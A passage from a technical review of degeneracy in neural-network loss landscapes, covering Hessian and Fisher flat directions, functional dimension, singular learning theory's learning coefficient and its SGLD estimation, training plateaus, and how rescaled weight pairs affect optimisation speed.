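∇L(θ)·v(θ) = 0.

This holds for every θ, so one can differentiate it again with respect to the weights. The product rule gives

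Hv + (Dv)ᵀ∇L = 0,

where H is the Hessian and Dv is the matrix of derivatives of v. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, build on this identity, which they credit to Kunin and colleagues (2021). At a critical point the gradient ∇L is zero, which leaves Hv = 0. The symmetry direction is then an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue 0.

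Away from a critical point, the second term remains. In the two-weight model, Hv = −(ab − 1)(b, −a). If a = b, this equals (1 − ab)v, so the eigenvalue along the rescaling is 1 − ab, which explains the −1 at (√2, √2). If training stops early at (0.949, 0.949), where ab is about 0.9, the eigenvalue is about 0.1.

The Fisher matrix F has no such second term. Let J be the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs, with a row for each output on each input and a column for each weight. A parameter symmetry keeps every output constant, so Jv = 0 at every setting of the weights. For squared error, F is JᵀJ divided by the number of inputs, so Fv = 0 everywhere too.

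The Hessian H is the sum of F and a residual term, which multiplies the network's errors by the second derivatives of its outputs. In the two-weight model, the residual term has rows (0, ab − 1) and (ab − 1, 0). The residual term is zero when the network fits every label exactly, so H and F are then equal. Kühn and Rosenow point out that F is also the Hessian computed with the network's current outputs as the labels. A program that computes Hessians can therefore also compute F.

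Ersoy and colleagues warn that one should count the independent directions v at the actual weights, not the dimension of the symmetry group. At (0, 0) the rescaling does not move the weights, so it supplies no direction. Both directions in weight space are still flat there because J is zero.

### Ranks and equations

The rank of J is the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the outputs. Subtracting it from the number of weights gives the number of flat directions of F, since J and F have the same null space. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, call the largest rank that any finite set of inputs can produce the functional dimension. It depends on the weights as well as the architecture. Their example is a network with seven parameters,

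f(x) = ReLU(e·ReLU(ax + b) + f·ReLU(cx + d) + g).

If d is negative and the other six are positive, the graph starts level and bends upwards twice. Five numbers describe it (the positions of the two bends, two slopes and a height), so the functional dimension is 5. The two flat directions are the rescalings of the two hidden neurons. If instead c and f are positive and the other five are negative, the output is zero up to a single bend and then rises in a straight line. Two numbers describe that graph, which leaves five flat directions. Both cases fill regions of positive volume in weight space, so no single count of flat directions is right for the whole architecture.

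For a ReLU network, the functional dimension is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron has a rescaling that leaves the network's function unchanged. A neuron that stays off for every input, even after small weight changes, keeps the network below this limit. In their study of hidden symmetries, Grigsby and colleagues estimated how often random networks reach this limit, using 5,000 settings of the weights for each architecture. At depth 4, 25%, 48% and 66% of networks reached it for widths 5, 10 and 15. At depth 6, only 1%, 3% and 5% did. By this estimate, nearly all the depth-6 networks had flat directions beyond those from rescaling.

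Shortcut connections change the number to subtract. A residual network adds each block's output to its input, so channels joined by a shortcut must be rescaled together. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* therefore subtracts only the channels of the first convolution and those inside the blocks when it compares predicted and measured ranks.

Measuring the rank requires enough inputs, because J has only one row for each output on each input. With few inputs, JJᵀ is easier to work with. This smaller matrix, called the neural tangent kernel, has the same rank.

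Cooper's figure of n − d dimensions, for n weights and d examples, comes from counting equations instead of computing derivatives. With ℓ outputs, the examples impose ℓd equations. If these are independent, each one lowers the dimension of the solution set by one, leaving n − ℓd. Cooper uses Sard's theorem to show that the equations are independent at every solution for almost all choices of labels, so an arbitrarily small change to the labels is enough to guarantee independence. Cooper proves separately that solutions exist for certain activations when the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, and *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) conjectures that much narrower networks suffice.

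A linear network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 3 outputs shows how the two counts relate. It has 20 × 20 + 3 × 20 = 460 weights. Ten examples in general position impose 30 equations and leave 430 flat directions. Twenty examples impose 60 equations and leave 400. With 1,000 examples there are 3,000 equations, more than the 460 weights, and Cooper's theorem no longer applies. But if another network of the same shape produced the labels, an exact fit still exists and has 400 flat directions. This is because the network's function is a 3 × 20 matrix with 60 entries, so the rank of J cannot exceed 60, however many examples there are.

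Real trained networks also have a large cluster of Hessian eigenvalues near zero. A shortage of data cannot fully explain this. Arjevani (2026) notes in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* that the cluster remains when examples far outnumber weights, and even for the loss averaged over the entire data distribution. Exact rescalings are also too few to explain the cluster, because they supply one direction per hidden neuron, while two neighbouring layers of h neurons have h² weights between them.

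### From exactly flat to nearly flat

Kühn and Rosenow trace most of the cluster to symmetries that would be exact if the network were linear. In the linear network with 460 weights, the invertible 20 × 20 matrices between the two layers account for all 400 flat directions. Kühn and Rosenow also construct these directions as perpendicular vectors from the singular value decompositions of the two weight matrices.

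The number of flat directions depends on the hidden width. With 2 hidden neurons, the network has 46 weights, giving 4 flat directions and 42 curved ones. Two hidden neurons cannot produce every 3 × 20 matrix, so subtracting the matrix's 60 entries from 46 gives a negative number instead of the correct count. With 10 hidden neurons, 170 of 230 directions are flat. Invertible matrices account for 100 of them. The other 70 are changes to the first layer that the second layer maps to zero, so here the fibre is larger than the orbit of the invertible matrices.

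Kühn and Rosenow move gradually from a linear to a nonlinear network by using an activation that returns z for positive z and (1 − ε)z for negative z. It is linear at ε = 0 and equals ReLU at ε = 1. A teacher network with random weights supplies the labels, and a student network has the same weights, so the loss is zero and the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix. Kühn and Rosenow use Gaussian inputs, which let them calculate the Hessian exactly instead of estimating it from a sample.

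The 20 rescalings stay exactly flat for every ε. The other 380 flat directions acquire a small curvature that grows as ε². For each of these directions v, Jv is zero when ε = 0, and a small ε changes J by an amount proportional to ε. The curvature along v is the average square of Jv, so halving ε divides the curvature by four. In this two-layer network, the ε² scaling holds for almost all of the small eigenvalues all the way to ReLU.

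Three of the 380 eigenvalues stop following the rule at around ε = 0.5 and become large. ReLU never returns a negative number, so the derivatives of the outputs no longer average to zero over the inputs. Their nonzero average adds one large eigenvalue per output.

| Activation | Exactly flat | Slightly curved | Strongly curved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (ε = 0) | 400 | 0 | 60 |
| Slightly nonlinear (small ε) | 20 | 380 | 60 |
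| ReLU (ε = 1) | 20 | 377 | 63 |

Kühn and Rosenow compare eigenvectors to test whether the ReLU network's slightly curved directions are the linear network's symmetry directions, because matching counts would not prove it. For each unit-length eigenvector of the ReLU network's Hessian, they compute the squared length of its projection onto the subspace spanned by the linear network's 400 flat directions. This overlap is 1 if the eigenvector lies entirely within that subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it.

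A random vector has an expected overlap of 400/460, or 0.87, with the flat subspace, because that subspace takes up most of weight space. Overlaps near 1 for the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues are therefore weak evidence on their own. The strong evidence is that the 60 leading eigenvectors, apart from those that come from the average derivative, have overlaps near 0. If the strongly curved directions are nearly orthogonal to the flat subspace, the remaining directions must lie mostly inside it.

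In a three-layer network, the separation is less clean. The overlap of the leading eigenvectors levels off at about 0.2, and the ε² rule fails before ε reaches 1.

A two-layer convolutional network that slides an 11-number filter along its input has 11 continuous symmetries if the input wraps around at the ends. Without wrapping, only the rescaling between the two layers remains an exact symmetry. The eigenvectors of the 11 smallest eigenvalues still overlap almost completely with the wrapped network's 11 symmetry directions. A random vector would have an overlap of only 0.055, so the high overlap here is unlikely to be due to chance.

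### A network trained on photographs

Kühn and Rosenow then trained a ReLU network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network has 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 neurons and ten outputs, for a total of 410,880 weights without biases. It classified 53% of the test images correctly, which is normal for this simple type of network. Cooper's theorem doesn't cover it because ReLU is not smooth, and because 50,000 training images with ten outputs each impose more equations than the network has weights.

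The comparison network has the same trained weights but no ReLUs. Its predicted number of strongly curved directions is the number of effective inputs times the number of effective outputs. Adding the same constant to every output doesn't change the softmax, so there are 9 effective outputs. The effective inputs are taken to be 100, because 100 directions in the space of images carry 90% of the variance. This gives a prediction of 900 strongly curved directions, about 0.2% of all directions in weight space.

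The measured eigenvectors agree with it. Apart from nine outliers, which again come from the average derivative, the 900 leading eigenvectors have an overlap near 0 with the flat subspace of the linear network. A random vector has an expected overlap of 0.998, with a standard deviation of about 0.0001, so chance cannot explain the values near 0. Beyond the 900th eigenvector, the overlap rises to nearly 1.

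The full Hessian would take more than a terabyte of memory, so only the 5,000 leading eigenvectors were computed. Together they span 95% of the linear network's 900 curved directions. The other 5%, or 45 dimensions, is spread across some 406,000 uncomputed eigenvectors, so their average overlap with the flat subspace must be about 0.9999.

The flat subspace in this comparison has 409,980 dimensions, and they have several origins:

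- 350,336 are changes to the first layer that the later layers of the linear network map to zero.
- 32,768 come from invertible matrices between layers.
- 26,748 change the function only for input directions with little variance.
- 128 come from the softmax shift.

Most of these directions slightly change the function of the actual ReLU network. Its known exact symmetries account for only 384 directions, 256 from rescaling each hidden neuron and 128 from softmax shifts.

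The figure of 900 also depends on how the authors prepared the images. They whitened the inputs, rescaling the 100 main directions to equal variance and leaving the others with much less, which creates a sharp boundary between inputs that matter and inputs that don't. When they trained on images with the original variances, test accuracy was about the same, but the eigenvalues showed no step at the 900th position and the overlap rose gradually. The 5,000 leading eigenvectors then covered 88% of the linear network's curved directions. The strongly curved directions still had little overlap with the flat subspace, but there was no clear cutoff between them and the rest.

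Arjevani explains the cluster by changing the architecture, the data or the measure of distance between weights, rather than removing the nonlinearity, until he reaches a nearby configuration whose Hessian is highly symmetric. These symmetries need not come from symmetries of the weights. For a three-layer ReLU network that sorts points into k groups, he finds minima at which only 2k − 1 eigenvalues stay clearly above zero. Returning to the original problem splits one repeated eigenvalue into k − 1 separate large ones, which fits the common observation that the number of outliers grows with the number of classes. Both accounts treat the small eigenvalues as zeros shifted by a perturbation. Kühn and Rosenow test theirs more directly on a network trained on real images, while Arjevani describes the largest eigenvalues in more detail.

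### How counts go wrong

Numerically computed eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so counting flat directions requires a cutoff. In the student–teacher network with ε = 0.01, the 380 slightly curved directions have about a ten-thousandth of the curvature they would have with ReLU. Raising the cutoff slightly could therefore change the count from 20 flat directions to 400.

A cutoff relative to the largest eigenvalue is no safer, because rescaling changes the eigenvalues. Take the model a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂ with all four weights equal to 1 and a target of 1 for each product. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, the loss has two curved directions, each with curvature 2. Changing (a₁, b₁) to (10, 0.1) raises one curvature to 100.01 without changing the function. A cutoff at 5% of the largest eigenvalue then discards the second direction, even though the exact rank is still 2.

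Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, argue that exact counts are too strict for practical purposes and set the tolerance by performance instead. They compute the Hessian against the model's own outputs, keep only the part of the learned weights that lies along the k leading eigenvectors, and find the smallest k that preserves a chosen level of performance. For students learning from a teacher of fixed width, this k grew by 10.8 per added neuron until the student was as wide as the teacher, and by only 1.7 after that, although each neuron added 21 parameters. On the MNIST handwritten digits, it kept growing roughly in proportion to the size of the network. The measure has a clearer meaning than an arbitrary cutoff, but rescaling ReLU neurons changes the leading eigenvectors, as Matveev and colleagues acknowledge, so two equivalent networks can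 get different values of k.

An input with little variance can make its weight look redundant when it isn't. In the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, if x₂ has a variance of 0.0001, the curvature for w₂ is also 0.0001, which could easily fall below the cutoff for counting as nonzero. But raising w₂ by 1 changes the output by 1 whenever x₂ is 1, so this direction is not a symmetry.

Training also usually stops before the gradient reaches zero. At (0.949, 0.949), the Hessian of the two-weight model has eigenvalues 1.7 and 0.1, which suggests two curved directions. The Fisher matrix has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0, which correctly indicates only one. Kühn and Rosenow's CIFAR-10 network was not at an exact critical point either. This is a reason to rely on their eigenvector comparison more than on the size of the network's smallest eigenvalues.

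An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, causes a similar error even when training has converged. Ersoy and colleagues add (β/2)(a² + b²) to the loss. In the two-weight model with β below 1, the minimum moves to a = b = √(1 − β), up to a change of both signs. There the penalised loss has curvature 2β along the rescaling direction, because moving along the hyperbola increases a² + b². The Fisher matrix is still zero in that direction because the outputs do not change, so the added curvature only distinguishes between weights that compute the same function.

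Leaving the penalty out of the Hessian afterwards, as Kühn and Rosenow do for their CIFAR-10 network, only partly solves this problem. With β = 0.1, the penalised minimum is at (0.949, 0.949) and the curvature along the rescaling is 0.2. The penalty contributes half of this directly. The other half remains in the Hessian of the error alone, because the penalty has moved the weights to a point where the gradient of the error is not zero.

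In wider linear networks the sign can reverse. Rotating the hidden neurons changes neither the function nor the total size of the weights, so the penalised loss stays flat in those directions. Ersoy and colleagues show that the error alone then has a curvature of −β, which cancels the penalty's contribution. A count based on the error's Hessian would find downward-curving directions where the function does not change, while the Fisher matrix gives zero for both the rotations and the rescalings.

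## Measuring degeneracy where the count of directions changes

The number of flat directions can differ between neighboring settings of the weights. This happens where neurons are dead or duplicated, because several valleys meet there. Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that Watanabe founded, handles such points by measuring the volume of good weights instead of counting directions.

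### Where valleys meet

Consider a network with two tanh neurons,

f(x) = v₁tanh(w₁x) + v₂tanh(w₂x),

and the target tanh(x). One neuron would be enough, so the network has one to spare. Each of these lines in its four-dimensional weight space fits the target exactly:

- v₁ = w₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0, with any w₂. The second neuron is dead.
- v₁ = w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The second neuron receives no input, and v₂ can take any value.
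- w₁ = w₂ = 1 and v₁ + v₂ = 1. The neurons are duplicates.

The line v₂ = 0 crosses the line w₂ = 0 where both weights are zero, and the duplicate line where w₂ = 1. The set of solutions is not smooth at these crossings because it has no single tangent direction there.

On the line v₂ = 0, the derivatives of the output with respect to v₁, w₁, v₂ and w₂ are tanh(x), x·tanh′(x), tanh(w₂x) and 0. At w₂ = 2, the first three are linearly independent, which leaves one flat direction. At w₂ = 1, tanh(x) appears twice, and at w₂ = 0, the third derivative is also zero, so both crossings have two flat directions.

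The duplicate line has two flat directions along its whole length, although the valley there is only one-dimensional. At v₁ = v₂ = ½, moving in the extra direction raises w₁ by δ and lowers w₂ by δ. The two changes cancel to first order, leaving a change of ½δ²x²tanh″(x) in the output, so the loss grows as δ⁴. The Hessian and the Fisher matrix are both zero in this direction, so neither can be used to tell it apart from a direction in which the loss never changes.

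### From directions to volume

Let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. What matters is how fast this volume shrinks as ε approaches zero. Three losses on the unit square, where a and b both run from 0 to 1, show the possibilities:

| Loss | Shape | V(ε) | Area at ε = 0.0001 | Area at ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | Bowl | (π/4)ε | 0.00008 | 0.0000008 |
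| a² | One valley | √ε | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| a²b² | Crossing valleys | √ε(1 + ½ln(1/ε)) | 0.056 | 0.0079 |

Dividing ε by 100 divides the area by 100 for the bowl, by 10 for the single valley and by about 7 for the crossing. In general, for losses given by convergent power series,

V(ε) ≈ cε^λ(ln(1/ε))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. A lower λ means more degeneracy. The bowl has λ = 1, while the valley and the crossing both have λ = ½. The crossing has m = 2, which produces the logarithm.

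When the loss is a sum of terms in separate directions, each curved direction adds ½ to λ, each direction in which the loss grows as the fourth power adds ¼, and each exactly flat direction adds nothing. The linear network with 460 weights and 60 curved directions therefore has λ = 30, whereas 460 curved directions would give 230. When the loss is a product of powers, λ depends only on the highest power. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses the example a²b⁴, for which λ = ¼.

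The two-neuron network contains all of these cases. The coefficients below are local, meaning they depend only on weights near the point in question.

| Weights | Flat directions | Loss nearby, in suitable coordinates | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₂ = 0, w₂ = 2 | 1 | Three squares | 1.5 |
| v₂ = 0, w₂ = 0 | 2 | Two squares plus a²b² | 1.5 |
| v₁ = v₂ = ½, w₁ = w₂ = 1 | 2 | Two squares plus a fourth power | 1.25 |
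| v₂ = 0, w₂ = 1 | 2 | Two squares plus a²b⁴ | 1.25 |

Three of these points have two flat directions but do not all have the same λ. For larger networks, it is hard to find coordinates in which the loss becomes a product of powers. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives a procedure that works for every polynomial in two variables. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) states that a formula for smooth points of the solution set can give a value far from the true one at the crossings.

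Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of the weights do not affect λ. Such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive bounds, so it can alter the constant c but not the exponent. In the two-weight model, λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the curvatures are 2 and 100.01 respectively.

### Which solutions Bayesian learning prefers

Bayesian learning keeps a whole distribution over weights instead of choosing one setting. It starts from a prior distribution and multiplies it by the probability that each setting assigns to the data. The result, once normalised, is the posterior. The free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to n examples, averaged over the prior. A low value means that the model as a whole predicted the data well. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states Watanabe's theorem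 for a model that can represent the true distribution:

Fₙ = nSₙ + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded remainder.

The true distribution would score nSₙ, and the λ ln n term is the extra loss from not knowing the weights in advance. In classical statistics, this term is (d/2) ln n for d weights. The average error on new data, measured in the same units as the loss, is about λ/n.

The formula also applies to the region around a single solution. If two regions fit the data equally well, the one with the lower λ gains posterior weight relative to the other as n grows. In the two-neuron network, the ratio of the posterior weight around a duplicated pair to that around v₂ = 0, w₂ = 2 grows as n^0.25. Ignoring constants, this is a factor of 10 for 10,000 examples.

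If the losses differ, the solution that the posterior favours can change as data accumulate. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a λ that is 5 lower. With 1,000 examples, the higher loss adds 10 units of free energy and the lower λ removes 35, so the posterior favours the solution with the higher loss. With 10,000 examples, the higher loss adds 100 units and the lower λ removes 46, so the posterior favours the solution with the lower loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that experiments have verified this theory for Bayesian learning in small models.

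A low λ does not mean that the function is simple in any ordinary sense. Joar Skalse objected in 2023 that a bias towards low λ cannot by itself explain why networks learn simple functions. Lau and colleagues agree and give as an example the model w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. λ is ½ if the target is f₁ and 1/16 if it is f₂, so the model needs less precision in w to represent the lookup table than the identity. They suspect that real networks are less arbitrary than this example, but they have no proof. Levine adds that the theory does not guarantee that the favoured solution will behave as its designers intended on unfamiliar inputs.

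### Estimating the coefficient by noisy sampling

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues estimate the local coefficient by disturbing the trained weights w* and measuring how much the loss rises:

1. Choose a distribution over weights proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²), with β = 1/ln n. The γ term keeps the samples near w*.
2. Start at w* and repeatedly take a small gradient step towards weights that are more probable under this distribution, using a random batch of examples. Add Gaussian noise after each step. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD.
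3. Discard the early samples, until the loss has stopped rising.
4. Average the loss over the remaining samples, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

The result approximates λ because of how far the noise spreads the samples along each direction. Along a direction with curvature h, the samples have variance 1/(nβh) if γ is negligible. Their average excess loss is h/2 times this variance, or 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives ½ whatever the curvature. A similar calculation gives ¼ for a direction along which the loss grows as the fourth power of distance.

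Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, because Miki Aoyagi had derived a formula for their learning coefficients. Across hundreds of random networks with up to about 100 million weights, the estimates closely followed the theoretical values. They remained accurate when the estimator started from weights found by ordinary training. However, the formula gives the lowest coefficient among all exact solutions, while the estimator measures the coefficient at one of them.

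Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this mismatch by constructing solutions whose local coefficients they could calculate exactly. Plain SGLD estimated the coefficients accurately at typical solutions but consistently underestimated them at the most degenerate ones. In networks with 10 million weights, the step sizes that gave the right average also made a significant fraction of runs diverge. Versions that adapt each weight's step size to its recent gradients were accurate over a wider range of settings, but somewhat overestimated the coefficients at typical solutions.

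No theorem explains why these samplers work as well as they do. The usual convergence proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance in weight space. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than that when N is greater than 1.

Lau and colleagues found that the step size is the most important setting. If the steps are too small, the chain doesn't spread far enough and the estimate is too low, while large steps make the estimate too high or cause the chain to diverge. The estimate can be negative if the chain moves to weights with a lower loss than w*. Raising γ prevents this, but a strong pull towards w* hides the shape of the loss.

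Rescaling the weights does not change λ, but it can change the estimate. For a quadratic loss, the expected contribution of a direction with curvature h is

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ).

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an equivalent formula. With 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086. For the two-weight model with γ = 1, the formula gives 0.50 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). With γ = 1,000, it gives 0.34 at (1, 1) and 0.50 at (10, 0.1), although both points define the same function.

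The step size causes another difference. With a noise variance of 0.0001 per step and the matching gradient step, the result is about 0.53 at (1, 1). At (10, 0.1), the same settings make each gradient step overshoot the valley and land more than four times as far away on the other side, so the chain is unstable.

Lau and colleagues obtained a constant estimate while rescaling two layers of a ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude. They set each layer's step size by hand, using the scaling factor they had applied. In an ordinary trained network this factor is unknown, so the sampler would have to learn suitable step sizes itself. The experiment shows that an invariant estimate is possible, but it doesn't show that the standard procedure gives one.

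### Results for language models

The true coefficient of a large language model is unknown, so researchers have to check estimates of it indirectly. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compared them with how well models compress. A solution with a lower λ occupies more volume, so its weights need less precision and rounding them should do less damage. The paper tested this on models with up to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a public family of language models with copies saved throughout training. Models with higher estimates were generally less compressible. For quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training.

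Ji and colleagues found that the sampler's standard settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its own size. The sampled weights therefore computed a different function and changed the model's predictions. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only that pull. Compressibility is useful evidence that the estimates track something real, but it doesn't show that they equal the local coefficient.

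Ji and colleagues instead varied the weights of one component at a time, either an attention head or a feedforward block, within a region where the predictions hardly changed. They measured all 144 components at 154 points in training and compared the results with how much the model's bracket matching depended on each component. Changes in total Fisher curvature had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in this dependence. Much of the correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, which limits what can be learned about any particular component from its total curvature.

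### Why training stalls near these points

Suppose a target requires two neurons, but training has found only the best one-neuron fit, v·tanh(wx). A two-neuron network can represent the same function with v₁ = sv, v₂ = (1 − s)v and w₁ = w₂ = w, for any s. The gradient is zero everywhere on this line, even though better solutions exist.

Now separate the incoming weights by δ while keeping their weighted average s·w₁ + (1 − s)·w₂ fixed. To second order, the loss changes by

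½s(1 − s)Bδ²,

where B is the average of (f(x) − y)·v·x²tanh″(wx) over the examples and y is the target output. The factor s(1 − s) is positive between s = 0 and s = 1 and negative outside. If B is positive, the line attracts nearby weights between those two values and repels them outside. If B is negative, the two behaviours change places.

Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari proved a general version of this in 2000. A critical point of a smaller network becomes a line of critical points in a larger one. Under certain conditions, part of the line consists of local minima, which attract the weights, and the rest consists of saddles, which repel them. Training can stay on the attracting part until noise moves the weights along the line to a repelling part. Escape from there still starts slowly, because the force separating the neurons is proportional to the distance between them. In 2008, Haikun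 Wei and colleagues distinguished plateaus on a singularity, where the line attracts the weights, from plateaus near one, where training only passes by.

If two neurons have exactly the same incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same gradient, so they stay identical unless noise separates them. Ersoy and colleagues cite Liu Ziyin's more general proof that gradient descent does not leave the subspaces defined by mirror symmetries.

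The two-weight model has its own plateau near (0, 0), where the gradient is zero although the target is 1. With a = b and infinitely small steps, the product p = ab follows dp/dt = 2p(1 − p). Starting from p = 10⁻⁶, it takes 6.9 units of time to reach ½ and another 2.3 to reach 0.99. Starting from 10⁻¹² doubles the time to reach ½ to 13.8. Levine describes how a deep linear network with several features to learn can repeat this process, with a long plateau before each drop in loss.

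### Do these theorems apply to gradient training?

Watanabe's theorems concern the Bayesian posterior, but almost nobody trains a large network by computing one. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) states that there is little prior reason to expect a local search method to prefer singular solutions.

In the two-weight model with target 0, the posterior and gradient descent can favor different weights. The loss is ½a²b², and the band of low-loss weights around the a-axis has a width proportional to 1/a, so the posterior slowly concentrates near (0, 0), where the axes cross. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves a² − b², so from (2, 1) it ends at (1.73, 0). It reaches (0, 0) only if a and b start with equal absolute values.

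One reply is that real training is noisy. With Gaussian noise of constant size added to every small step, the weights eventually follow a posterior distribution. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out, though, that removing the noise and then training for a long time can produce a different result from training for a long time and then removing the noise. Also, unlike constant noise, the noise from random batches disappears once a network fits every example exactly, because every batch then has a zero gradient. The weights then stay where they are, whatever their λ.

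Another, narrower reply is to treat the neighbourhood of each point along the training path as its own Bayesian model, an approach described in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026). The coefficient then describes the solution that training reached, and it can be useful without explaining why training reached it.

Some experimental evidence also supports the stronger claim. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy. But these settings may also change the sizes and curvatures of the weights, and the estimator is sensitive to both, so the lower estimates could come from those changes rather than from a preference for low λ.

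Levine lists the connection between the two kinds of learning as an open problem and proposes starting with deep linear networks. Even for these networks, degeneracy at a plateau still needs a definition. A plateau lies near a saddle, where some nearby weights have a lower loss, so the volume of weights whose loss is at most ε above the saddle's does not shrink to zero as ε does. Levine suggests instead measuring the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below.

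## Training speed when paired weights are out of balance

Rescaling a pair of weights changes their gradients, which the optimiser uses to compute its steps. Two equivalent networks can therefore compute different functions after a single training step. Whether the rescaling slows training depends on the optimiser, the step size and the other weights that share the same step size.

### How gradients scale

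Suppose that A and B are two weight matrices and that L(cA, B/c) = L(A, B) for every positive c. Differentiating both sides with respect to A gives

c·∇_A L(cA, B/c) = ∇_A L(A, B),

where the factor c on the left comes from the chain rule. Multiplying A by c therefore multiplies its gradient by 1/c. By the same argument, dividing B by c multiplies its gradient by c. Kim, who credits this law to Laurent Dinh and colleagues (2017), measured gradient norms in a transformer with 1.2 billion weights and found them within 0.16% of the predicted values.

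In the two-weight model, the points (1, 0.9) and (10, 0.09) both have a product of 0.9. The gradient, (ab − 1)(b, a), is (−0.09, −0.1) at the first point and (−0.009, −1) at the second. Making a ten times larger and b ten times smaller therefore makes the gradient for a ten times smaller and the gradient for b ten times larger.

The difference is even larger relative to the size of the weights. With a step size of 0.001, gradient descent raises b by 0.011% at the first point and by 1.1% at the second, a hundred times as much. The percentage increase in a is a hundred times smaller at the second point than at the first. These two effects do not cancel in the product ab. To first order, a step of size η changes the product by η(1 − ab)(a² + b²), which is about 0.0002 at the first point and 0.01 at the second.

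### Two pairs with one step size

In the earlier model f(x₁, x₂) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, the inputs are independent with variance 1, and each product has a target of 1. Suppose the first pair starts near (10, 0.1) and the second near (1, 1), each with a product of 0.9. The curvatures are about 100.01 and 2, so each step multiplies the first product's error by about 1 − 100.01η and the second's by about 1 − 2η.

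The first pair is stable only if η is below 0.02. At η = 0.01 it converges almost at once, but the second pair's error shrinks by only 2% per step. The best compromise is η = 2/(100.01 + 2), or about 0.0196. Both errors then shrink by about 4% per step, and the first also changes sign each time. Reducing both errors from 0.1 to 0.001 takes nearly 120 steps.

If the first pair also starts near (1, 1), both curvatures are 2 and the step size can be 0.5. The same reduction then takes two steps, even though the starting function is the same in both cases.

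### When imbalance speeds up learning

Theoretical work on linear networks seems to show the opposite. It usually studies gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the product p = ab of the two-weight model follows

dp/dt = (1 − p)(a² + b²) = (1 − p)√((a² − b²)² + 4p²).

Gradient flow conserves the imbalance a² − b², so a pair that starts with a larger imbalance learns faster at every value of the product p. The error falls fifty times as fast at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). Imbalance also shortens the plateau near zero. The pair (1, 10⁻⁶) reaches a product of ½ in 0.6 units of time, while a balanced pair with the same starting product takes 6.9.

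Tarmoun, Franca and colleagues solve the equations for two-layer linear networks in *Understanding the Dynamics of Gradient Flow in Overparameterized Linear models* (2021). In these networks, a difference between two matrices replaces a² − b², and the speed of convergence depends on the magnitude of that difference. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) gives a lower bound on the rate, which it credits to Min and colleagues. If the level of imbalance is positive at the start, the loss falls exponentially, at a rate at least proportional to that level. In the two-weight model, the corresponding bound is 2|a² − b²|. *On the ISS Property of the Gradient Flow* (2023) finds a similar acceleration near the set of solutions.

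These results do not conflict with the example of the two pairs, because speed under gradient flow is measured per unit of time, not per step. Larger steps cover a given time in fewer steps, but a steep valley requires a small step size η. For a single pair, the faster progress per unit of time and the smaller steps cancel out, because progress per step depends on η(a² + b²) and the largest stable η is proportional to 1/(a² + b²). With a well-chosen step size, a single imbalanced pair therefore learns about as fast per step near the minimum as a balanced one.

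The flow results describe training well when the step size is far below every pair's limit. At η = 0.001, the error at (10, 0.1) shrinks by 10% per step and the error at (1, 1) by 0.2%, so the imbalanced pair learns faster without slowing the other. Imbalance becomes harmful when it forces the whole network to use a smaller step size. The harm then depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures that share a step size.

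Balancing the two weights in a pair is not always best. If x₁ has a variance of 1 and x₂ has a variance of 0.01, two pairs at (1, 1) have curvatures of 2 and 0.02. Moving the second pair to (14.1, 0.071) raises its curvature to about 2, so both products then learn at about the same speed.

### Why Adam only reduces the problem

Most large models are trained with Adam or a variant of it. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A small constant, ε, prevents division by zero. The variant AdamW also shrinks all the weights slightly at each step.

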